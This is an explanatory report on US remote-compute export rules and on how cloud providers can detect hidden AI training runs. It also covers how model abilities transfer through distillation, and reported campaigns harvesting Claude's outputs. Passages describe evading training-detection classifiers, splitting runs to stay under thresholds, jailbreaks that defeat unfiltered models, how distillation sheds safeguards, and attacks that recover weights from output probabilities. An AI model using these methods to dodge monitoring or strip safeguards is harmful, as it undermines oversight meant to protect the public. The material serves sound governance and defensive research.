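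### Answers from a model hosted abroad

An American developer might rent 5,000 H100s in Japan, run its model on them and sell answers through an API to a company in Beijing. The data centre's direct customer is American, and the Beijing company does not control the chips. Whether section 744.24 applies depends on how the Bureau interprets its explanation of indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the explanation as covering a customer that is training models for a company from a listed country, taking part in such training, or "providing SI models to a D:5 company". D:5 is the regulations' name for the group of embargoed countries.

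On a narrow reading, a developer provides a model only when it hands over the weights or sets up a copy for the customer to control, so API access does not count. The Bureau's older advice on hosted software supports this reading. Under that advice, letting foreign users work with software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it. The 2026 rule also repeals the control on model weights, which would be odd if the Bureau meant to restrict access to models generally.

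Commerce has also directly restricted foreign access to particular models. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring licences before anyone abroad could use the company's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The order applied to the named models regardless of where the chips were.

The broad reading matches ordinary usage, since people commonly say that a company provides a model when it sells access through an API. It also fits the Bureau's aim of preventing "indirect access" to computing power, because every answer that the Beijing company buys requires computation in Japan. The recommender exemption adds some support because it excludes systems that generate text, which suggests that the Bureau saw running such systems for Chinese companies as part of the problem. That evidence is weak, though,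 because a Chinese company can also rent chips and run a text generator itself.

Law firms' summaries do not settle the matter. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a licence requirement that applies when remote access is used to train or "supply" models for listed companies, but "supply" is as ambiguous as "provide".

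Even if API access counts, the Bureau would have to decide how much capacity to attribute to the customer. A customer who bought ten million answers over a month from a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1 would keep only about eight H100s busy at 40% of peak, or roughly 1% of the threshold. The developer's whole cluster has 79 million TPP. The definition of aggregate TPP covers adding up the chips in a group, but not dividing a chip among the thousands of customers who share it. A single Chinese API customer could trigger the licence requirement if the Bureau counted the whole cluster, but few API customers would come close to the threshold if it counted only their share.

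The text leaves both questions open. Neither arises for a model hosted in the United States, because the rule does not cover data centres there.

### The dispute over the Bureau's authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute behind these regulations. WilmerHale doubts that it clearly allows the Bureau to regulate a foreign company's sale of computing capacity. The firm points to the Bureau's longstanding advice that such services were outside its rules, and to the Bureau's support for the Remote Access Security Act. Asking Congress to change the law suggests that the Bureau lacked this power but does not prove it, because an agency may ask for an explicit power to avoid litigation over one it believes it already has.

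The Bureau can defend the rule on the ground that it formally still controls chips and, like other export controls, makes a licence depend on their use. Wiley says in its alert that the rule considerably narrows the older position on cloud services but does not completely overturn it. Jones Day nevertheless concludes that the United States now bases some licence requirements on services.

The defence is strongest for new shipments, where the Bureau is deciding whether a chip may go to a particular buyer. It is weaker when the chips have already arrived, because the Bureau must then treat a new rental contract as a transfer of the hardware. The 90-day deadline is the hardest part to justify, because a data centre that keeps serving the same Chinese customer with the same chips has neither received anything nor changed how it uses them. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which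 prohibition the required licence would lift. That may be why the Bureau threatens such data centres with restrictions on future exports, where its power is much clearer.

A second dispute concerns rentals before November 2026. The Bureau now maintains that its October 2023 control on chips "for an entity" from a listed country always covered some of them. In its view, chips were "for" a Chinese company if that company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total computing power. Under this interpretation, a seller needed a licence in 2024 to supply 2,000 H100s to a data centre that would rent 1,200 of them to a Chinese company. If the data centre had 20,000 H100s and rented 1,200 to the Chinese company, the old control would not have applied on this ground, but the new one does.

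Many companies did not understand the 2023 rule that way. The National Law Review commentary ridicules the idea that the prohibition had existed unnoticed all along, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's statements about earlier deployments "contestable". The Bureau's reading of the words "for an entity" is possible, but they do not mention remote use or a 50% test, and the advice from 2009 and 2014 supported the opposite reading.

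The Bureau has asked companies to voluntarily disclose violations of the 2023 control under its current interpretation. A data centre's supplier that does so would be admitting to a violation that a court might not recognise. Katten recommends consulting a lawyer first.

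## What a compute provider can tell about a customer's work

A cloud company that must report large training runs first has to recognise them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues argue that providers can do so with information most of them already collect.

They compare compute providers to airlines, which must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding to people who break the rules. Compute providers would similarly protect customers' models from theft, record how much computing power each customer used, verify what customers say about their work, and cut off those who violate regulations. The reporting duty in the January 2024 proposal relies heavily on verification because it depends on the provider's "knowledge".

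Heim and colleagues claim that a provider can tell what kind of work a customer is doing, and how many operations it takes, without reading any code or data. They call the first workload classification and the second compute accounting. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect the necessary measurements already, in order to improve their services. Heim and colleagues limit their claim to large jobs, and consider classification "likely feasible" for large-scale pre-training and inference.

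### What each signal shows

Billing records are the simplest signal and the hardest to falsify. They put an upper limit on the number of operations a customer can have performed. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so the provider can rule out a run of 10^26 on those machines without knowing anything else about the work. A customer that rents 100,000 H100s for the same period could have completed such a run, but it could also have used the machines to serve a popular chatbot.

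Network traffic helps distinguish training from inference. In large-scale training, thousands of chips process different pieces of text and must combine their results before the next step can begin. This creates heavy, regular traffic between servers but little traffic with the outside world. A chatbot usually runs as many separate copies of a model, each on a few chips. The copies exchange little with one another but constantly receive queries and send answers. Traffic inside a single server is less informative. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that both training and inference benefit from splitting work across neighbouring chips.

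Utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity in use, tends to stay constant during training because the developer can feed in data as fast as the chips process it. During inference it rises and falls with demand. Providers can measure utilisation with existing tools, but Heim and colleagues note that this is difficult on "bare-metal" machines, where the customer controls all the software.

Power draw also differs between inference and training. Inference requests often arrive in bursts, and *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) describes how these make a chip's power use swing between idle and near its peak. Power use in training is more regular. Thousands of chips compute together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* this cycle repeats about once a second.

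Training also produces a recognisable pattern in the power draw of a single chip. Each training step ends with an optimiser update, which changes the model's parameters. During the update, the chip mostly moves data to and from memory, so its power draw briefly dips. Inference doesn't change the parameters, so it has no such dip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update was the clearest sign of training.

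### How well classification works

When Heim and colleagues wrote their paper, the evidence came from research on computing clusters in general. Classifiers trained on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT cluster could distinguish AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that commercial providers would do as well, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

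Few studies have since tested whether a classifier can recognise AI training that someone is trying to hide. The broadest is *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Its data are nine standard readings, including power, temperature, utilisation and memory use, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop's to the B200. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, missing about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagging 3% of other work.

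A 3% false positive rate is high for a reporting duty. A provider that applied the classifier to 1,000 chatbots, simulations and rendering jobs would wrongly flag about 30 of them as training. It could discard most of these by looking only at customers with enough chips for a reportable run, so it would have to rely heavily on billing records.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their classifier with 20 families of disguises, retraining it after each round. The classifier always detected disguises it had been trained on. It detected the hardest new ones, designed by an evader who could study its inner workings, only 43 to 87% of the time. The most successful disguise used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, and hid the brief updates among long stretches of inference.

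Gargiulo and Kulp had the same difficulty with a different instrument. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. It initially detected LoRA fine-tuning mixed with inference only 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during the optimiser update raised that rate to at least 98%. The four ways of disguising training that they tested slowed it by between 28 and 69%.

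These classifiers may do worse on work that their makers did not anticipate. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to his own recordings from an H200. One classified all prompt processing, the stage of inference in which a model reads its input, as training. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed a training run that shared the chip with inference. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier transferred well to types of chip it was not trained on, but the jobs in that test were largely the same.

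Kimpson's alternative is a detector that learns what the customer's declared work looks like and flags everything else. It learned only from recordings of inference and idle time. It caught all 188 training episodes that he had hidden in a day's recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method depends on reference recordings that contain only the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one of the disguised runs that it had caught before.

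Heim and colleagues suggest a similar procedure, in which large customers declare their work and the provider checks the declaration. But the approach suits a customer that runs one chatbot for months better than one that changes its software every day. An alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration, and Kimpson's detector also flagged almost all undeclared work unrelated to AI.

The largest gap in this evidence is that the tests were small. Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384. Larger runs may be easier to recognise, since Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of their disguised multi-chip runs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* supports this with a simulation of a whole site, in which power readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised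 runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But nobody has yet checked the simulation against measurements from a real data centre, and according to the paper, large batches of inference could produce a similar rhythm in power use.

### Reinforcement learning, small jobs and split runs

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, although its purpose is training. By the rule of thumb given earlier, each token takes about 2 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. If a developer generates four answers of equal length for every one it trains on, generation takes 8 operations for every 6 of training. A provider that counted only the training operations would miss more than half of the total.

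None of these studies reports results for reinforcement learning. Kimpson's hidden episodes are the closest case, because they alternated with inference on the same chip. A developer can also generate answers on one group of chips and train on another. A classifier would then correctly identify the first group's work as inference, and the provider would have to notice that both groups belonged to one project. Measurements cannot settle the separate question of whether the law counts the generated answers towards the size of the run.

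A provider may well recognise fine-tuning as training, but a small job gives no reason for concern. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^19 operations, which a single server with eight H100s could perform in just over four hours. Many customers rent that much for ordinary purposes. Such a job is even harder to detect outside the cloud. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable, and cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less hardware than that.

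Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a large run among several cloud companies is impractical if the threshold is just above the computation used to train the largest existing models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much computation, so a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. The argument holds for a run of 10^27 operations, but a run of 1.5 × 10^26 needs only two providers. The developer could train for six weeks at one company, then copy the partly trained model to the other and continue there.

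Heim and colleagues' partial answer is to record the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer that runs 50,000 rented H100s at 40% of peak speed for six weeks stays below 10^26 operations, but would exceed that total in about two months. The provider could treat that rate as a warning sign and compare records with other companies where the law allows. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this defence depends on each company classifying its own share of the run as training.

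Splitting a run across many small clusters at the same time is harder, because the chips must keep exchanging results over slower connections. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that better distributed training methods could make this practical. It suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent developer might be able to hide the transfers.

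Developers that own their chips have no outside provider to observe them. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and inspections for these developers. An inspector can't rely on the chips' own readings alone, because the developer controls the software that reports them. An external power meter avoids this problem but measures computation poorly, because the energy needed per operation varies with the data and the number format.

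In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much hidden work on Nvidia A100 chips a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a less precise number format that runs faster. It fell to about 6% under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work.

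### Training data and customer confidentiality

All these signals describe the computation, not the training data. Training on a billion tokens of textbooks takes the same number of operations as training on a billion tokens of a competing model's answers, and produces the same pattern of network traffic and power use. The size of the upload is little help either, because text is small compared with a large model. A billion tokens of English text take up roughly 4 gigabytes, while the parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

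If a customer uses rented machines to collect answers from another company's API, the provider might notice the connections. But many ordinary applications make such connections, and the customer can collect the answers elsewhere and upload them as a file.

The provider could learn more by opening the customer's files, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable. Cloud companies generally look at customer data only with permission, to keep their systems running, or when the law requires it, and customers trust them with valuable models on those terms. Foreign customers add a further difficulty because European courts have twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government, and only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

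Rahman and Tajdari present their method as a way to avoid the conflict, because readings such as temperature and power contain no code or text. But more detailed measurements can expose a customer's work. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the design and even the weights of neural networks. A regulator that asks for finer measurements to catch disguised training may therefore put customers' secrets at risk.

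Confidential computing could let customers prove facts about their work without showing it to the provider. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected mode that hides code and data from the machine's operator and can issue a signed statement about what ran. In principle, a customer could use this to prove that it trained on a particular dataset. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tested such proofs in commercial use. Even a reliable proof would not show who or what wrote the dataset.

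Proposals for international inspections go further. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes network taps that record random samples of the data entering and leaving each chip. Sampling is necessary because a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places the tap at the edge of the data centre, where it captures all traffic with the outside world. This tap is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, but it does not directly prevent the work. Scher lists the review of training data as a separate task from monitoring how chips are used.

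## How a model's abilities pass through its outputs

A compute provider cannot see whether a customer is training a model on another model's answers. How much this matters depends on how much ability the customer's model can gain from those answers.

A capability transfers through outputs when training with a teacher's outputs makes a student better at a task than the same training without them. The difference between the two scores is the size of the transfer. It is often easier to interpret as a share of the gap between student and teacher:

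share of gap closed = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

A student that rises from 20% to 50% on a test where its teacher scores 60% has closed three quarters of the gap.

Strictly measuring the effect of a teacher model's outputs requires training the same starting model twice, once with those outputs and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders cannot do this for a leading Chinese model because they lack the starting model and the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The controlled evidence therefore comes from much smaller student models.

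### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer, not just from the teacher's top answer. An image classifier shown a photograph of a BMW, for example, gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that these ratios contain much of what the network has learned about how to generalise, and they trained the student to reproduce them.

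The network computes a raw score z for each label and converts the scores to probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, so small ones have more influence on training. With scores of 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 1% at T = 1, but 52%, 29% and 19% at T = 5.

The student's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

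C = −Σ_i p_i log q_i,

where p_i is the teacher's probability for label i and q_i is the student's, both at the same high temperature. The gradient for each of the student's scores is (q_i − p_i) / T, so training raises a score when the student's probability is below the teacher's and lowers it when it is above. Hinton and colleagues multiply this loss by T² when they combine it with ordinary training on correct labels, because high temperatures shrink its gradients.

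"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) reports tests on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74 errors, which closed 91% of the gap. In another test, the smaller network's training data contained no 3s. After a correction for its bias against that answer, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probability that the large network gave to "3" when it saw other digits.

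The same loss works for language models, which give a probability to every possible next token. But a student's developer needs those probabilities to compute it, and most APIs no longer supply them in full. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), they were widely available in the early days, but many providers have since restricted them. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI therefore describes today's distillation from closed models as a kind of synthetic data.

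### Training on written answers

When the teacher returns only text, the developer trains the student to predict that text. For a question q and an answer made of the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) gives the loss as

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | q, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

averaged over all the question-answer pairs. P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. This is Hinton's loss at T = 1, with the teacher's probabilities replaced by certainty about whichever token the teacher happened to write. Asking the same question many times would gradually reveal the probabilities, but it would take many more queries.

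Suppose a customer sends the question "Pens cost $2 for three. How much do 12 pens cost?" and the teacher model returns "Twelve pens make 4 groups of three, so they cost 4 × $2 = $8." The customer stores the question and answer as one training pair.

During training, software feeds the student the question and the first words of the reply, "Twelve pens make". Suppose the student gives the next token a 20% probability of being "4", 70% of being "12" and 10% of being "3". The loss for this token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The gradients for the three scores are the student's probabilities minus the target:

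- "4": 0.2 − 1 = −0.8
- "12": 0.7 − 0 = 0.7
- "3": 0.1 − 0 = 0.1

A step of size 0.5 against the gradient adds 0.4 to the score for "4" and subtracts 0.35 and 0.05 from the other two scores. This raises the probability of "4" to 34% and lowers the loss to 1.09. In a real run, the software changes the parameters that produce the scores, so the update also affects how the student answers similar questions about eggs or train tickets. Training on many answers can therefore teach the student a skill as well as the answers themselves.

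### Reasoning, agent records and grading

Models built for hard problems write a long reasoning trace, including false starts and checks, before the final answer. Training on a trace uses the same loss, but it gives the student many more tokens to learn from and includes the steps the teacher took to reach its answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually return only a summary of the trace.

A student model can also learn from records of an agent's work. An agent is a model that acts through software, such as by opening web pages or running commands, and a record lists its actions and their results. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on such records completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a test of work on websites, when the records included the teacher's reasoning, and 33.6% when they contained only the actions. Cutting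 off each piece of reasoning after 500 characters lowered the result to 31.0%, which was worse than leaving the reasoning out. A customer can usually record the actions even if the provider hides the reasoning, because the customer's own software carries them out.

A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning. The student trains on its own text, and the teacher contributes only a score. A simple program can check a sum, but CNAS notes that judging whether a whole codebase has been correctly converted to another programming language takes a very capable model. Lambert doubts that grading by a teacher helps much. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he calls it messy and says developers could not afford to use the strongest models for it.

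Advice may carry more information than a score. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model consults a teacher in writing during long tasks, then learns from its successful attempts so that it can work alone. The trained student scored 59.8 when working alone, compared with 52.1 if it had learned only from its own unassisted successes and 47.5 if it had consulted the teacher but skipped the distillation step. On Terminal-Bench, a separate test of command-line work, a student with 9 billion parameters gained 9.9 points.

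| Form of distillation | What the student's developer needs | Does an ordinary API supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probability for every possible token | Rarely; at most for the likeliest tokens |
| Written answers | The text of the answer | Yes |
| Reasoning traces | The full trace | Usually only a summary |
| Agent records | Actions and their results | Usually |
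| Grading and advice | A score or comment on the student's attempt | Yes |

The table describes what is technically possible. Providers' terms have long prohibited using outputs to build competing models.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early experiments suggested that student models learned little from written answers. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations, mostly with ChatGPT. Crowd workers who compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's still rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

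Results differed on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters scored 20 before training on ChatGPT's outputs and 15 afterward, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitating models had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained model also used one 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. The models wrote confidently but were often wrong, and crowd workers without specialist knowledge tended to miss the errors.

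Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions. After fine-tuning on them, the same LLaMA model's score on Natural Questions rose from 20 to 27, closing 64% of the gap with ChatGPT. They concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge already in the model, and that starting with a better model would help more than further imitation.

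In early 2025, DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* showed how much a better starting model and reasoning traces could achieve together. The paper introduced R1, a reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, and smaller models distilled from it. One of the smaller models, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, compared with 79.8% for R1.

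The second result needed far fewer examples. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these for 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when software forced it to reason for longer. Gemini scored 60.0%, which is one more correct answer on the 30-problem test.

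Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial further gain, and a grading model judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. The student probably learned to reason at length with knowledge it already had, since 1,000 solutions, nearly half of them wrong, could hardly teach it much new mathematics. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' explanation.

### Access to reasoning

More recent experiments separate the effects of reasoning, data and the student model's own ability. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two large open models answer questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense, and kept about 283,000 correct solutions from each. They trained students on the full reasoning, on shortened reasoning and on the final answers alone. The table gives overall accuracy for students of the larger teacher, Qwen3.5-397B, after LoRA fine-tuning. The shortened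 reasoning averaged 14% of its original length.

| Student | Full reasoning | Shortened reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 52.8% | 50.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.7% | 62.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 86.2% | 83.0% | 78.1% |

Training on full reasoning worked best in every comparison, but the shortened version kept most of the benefit. Training on bare answers was also unstable. When Griot and colleagues updated all the parameters instead of using LoRA, the smallest student's accuracy fell to 0.1%, and it almost always wrote until it reached the length limit.

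Training a student on a teacher's answers without the reasoning can damage an ability the student already has. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters scored 68.4% on a mathematics test before distillation and 31.4% after training on such answers. Training on complete solutions left its score at 67.8%, so distillation didn't improve the student's performance on this test even though the teacher was a newer Qwen model twice its size.

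In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on reasoning traces from three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the Llama model's accuracy rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, depending on which model produced the traces. Training on questions and answers alone gave 3.4%. On the harder MATH test, training on the traces gave 12% to 16%, little better than the 11% from questions and answers alone. The Llama model's starting score on GSM8K was so low that part of its gain there probably came from learning how to set out a solution.

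### The number of examples and the student's own strength

Whether a thousand good examples are enough, as in the s1 result, depends on what the student lacks. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a student learned chemistry tasks from a specialist teacher. Its score on those tasks rose from 19.3 to 32.5 as the training set grew from 50,000 to 360,000 examples, with no sign of levelling off, while its scores on unrelated tasks fell modestly. These chemistry tasks may require knowledge that a general model lacks, whereas competition mathematics mostly needs techniques that are common on the web.

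Small student models can stop benefiting from more data or more teachers. *AgentArk* (2026) distilled the combined work of several cooperating models. A student with 0.6 billion parameters often stagnated or even got worse with more data, and using more than five teachers gave no further benefit. A student with 8 billion parameters continued to improve modestly as the number of teachers grew.

The strongest model is not always the best teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that models with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often taught worse than one with 32 billion. Reasoning traces from an unfamiliar family of models tended to work badly. *TraceForge* (2026) supports this with a more direct comparison, in which the questions and answers stayed fixed but the teacher's reasoning was replaced with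 reasoning written in the style of the student's own model family. Students trained on the replacements did better by 3.7 and 7.1 points. A company that harvests outputs from the best available model may therefore still have a lot of work to do before its student can use them.

That work increasingly includes reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained several small models on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone. Based on what the student can solve in many attempts, they argue that distillation makes it try a wider range of solutions, including some it would almost never have produced before. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful ones more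 frequent. They tested the combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, so it might work differently at the scale of a leading laboratory.

People who train larger models describe similar roles for distillation and reinforcement learning. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, calls distilled data mostly a "cold start" and credits reinforcement learning with the large gains. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and contributes a shrinking share of a model's final performance as reinforcement learning grows. Their views are informed but rest on experience with their own models, and both work for organisations that use distillation.

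### What transfers poorly, and whether a student can overtake its teacher

The most consistent finding across the experiments is that a student model improves on tasks like those in its examples and gains little elsewhere. Copying a general model's full range of abilities would therefore take an enormous and varied collection of its answers. Rare facts are especially hard to transfer because each has to appear in the data.

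This could explain why Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles. CNAS cautions that the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers had focused their limited resources on the most useful skills.

Developers can train a student on better answers than its teacher usually gives. Gudibande and colleagues thought that a teacher's ability roughly limits its student's, which is a sensible expectation for pure imitation, but developers can also filter the teacher's answers. If a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time, and the developer asks four times and keeps only correct solutions, 97% of the problems will end up with at least one. Using several teachers can also be better than using one. In a speech recognition test, Hinton and colleagues distilled ten networks into a single network the same size as each of them. It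 classified 60.8% of sound frames correctly, compared with 58.9% for a network trained in the ordinary way and 61.1% for the ten together.

Commercial student models have also overtaken their teachers. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus within the company.

Overtaking a rival is harder than catching up, since the rival's next model may be ready before the student model is. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that training on rivals' outputs mainly helps a developer catch up. A White House memorandum of April 2026 went further, saying that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true until a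 few months earlier and cites the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. But a strong result in one field does not show how much of the skill came from a teacher model and how much from the developer's own training.

### What happens to safeguards

A commercial model's developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and the provider runs separate filters and monitoring around it to guard against misuse. A student model can learn the refusals from examples. Gudibande and colleagues' student models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because they learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did.

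But this depends on the examples. A developer who collects only mathematics and code will have few refusals in the data, and can delete any that appear. The student then keeps whatever safeguards its starting model had, unless the new training weakens them. The forum post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* describes one company's test, which is consistent with this. DeepSeek's model handled politically sensitive questions in a distinctive way, but the student answered them as its American starting model did. The evidence is weak because the company was testing its own product.

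The provider's filters never transfer, because they are not part of the model. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions without its external filter and 8.5% with it. When the testers added jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to defeat a model's training, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% without the filter and 4.3% with it. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter. A student distilled from a closed American model likewise lacks the provider's filters, and its developer must decide whether to build new ones.

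### Theft, parameter recovery and permitted distillation

An attacker can try to calculate a model's weights from its outputs instead of stealing them. The attacker sends chosen inputs, records the exact probabilities the model returns, and solves for weights that would produce them. Libon and colleagues say many providers restricted access to probabilities because of this risk. Distillation does not recover any of the teacher's weights. Allouah and colleagues' student was still a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, whichever company's model it learned from.

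Permitted distillation uses the same techniques as output harvesting. Helen Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that academics routinely distil commercial models for research. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as a common step in training that year's leading models. Whether distillation is permitted depends on who owns the teacher model and what its terms allow. *TraceForge*, for example, took its training examples only from Qwen3.8-Max because that model's terms permit it.

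*TraceForge* also describes a variant for developers who worry about using any answers from Claude or OpenAI's models. The student's own model family writes the reasoning, a permitted model writes the answer, and no text from a restricted model enters the training data. *TraceForge* claims that this removes any question about where the data came from, but that is true only if no answer from a restricted model guided the reasoning. A model can still influence the training data even if its text has been completely reworded.

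DeepSeek says it trained the base model behind R1 on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that the base model may have gained knowledge from these answers indirectly, but says it did not intentionally include such answers in the final phase of pre-training. If this account is accurate, some capability may have transferred even though DeepSeek did not collect the answers through OpenAI's API.

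Gudibande and colleagues deliberately gathered ChatGPT conversations, but they took them from websites where users had posted them, so they didn't have to query OpenAI's API for them. Their student models would have trained on the same text if the researchers had bought it through the API. Similarly, a model that introduces itself as Claude has probably trained on Claude's outputs, but the introduction alone doesn't show whether its developer got them by querying Claude or found them on the web.

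## Reported harvesting campaigns and how they were found

A company that serves a model through an API can search its records for customers who collect answers in bulk. American developers have done so, and their reports are the main public evidence of output harvesting. The most detailed, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a query and the model's answer.

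### The February 2026 disclosures

Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to the developer MiniMax. The queries focused on agentic coding and on using and coordinating software tools. Anthropic discovered the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

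Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, generated more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through hundreds of accounts. It sought answers on agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and building agents that operate a computer. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

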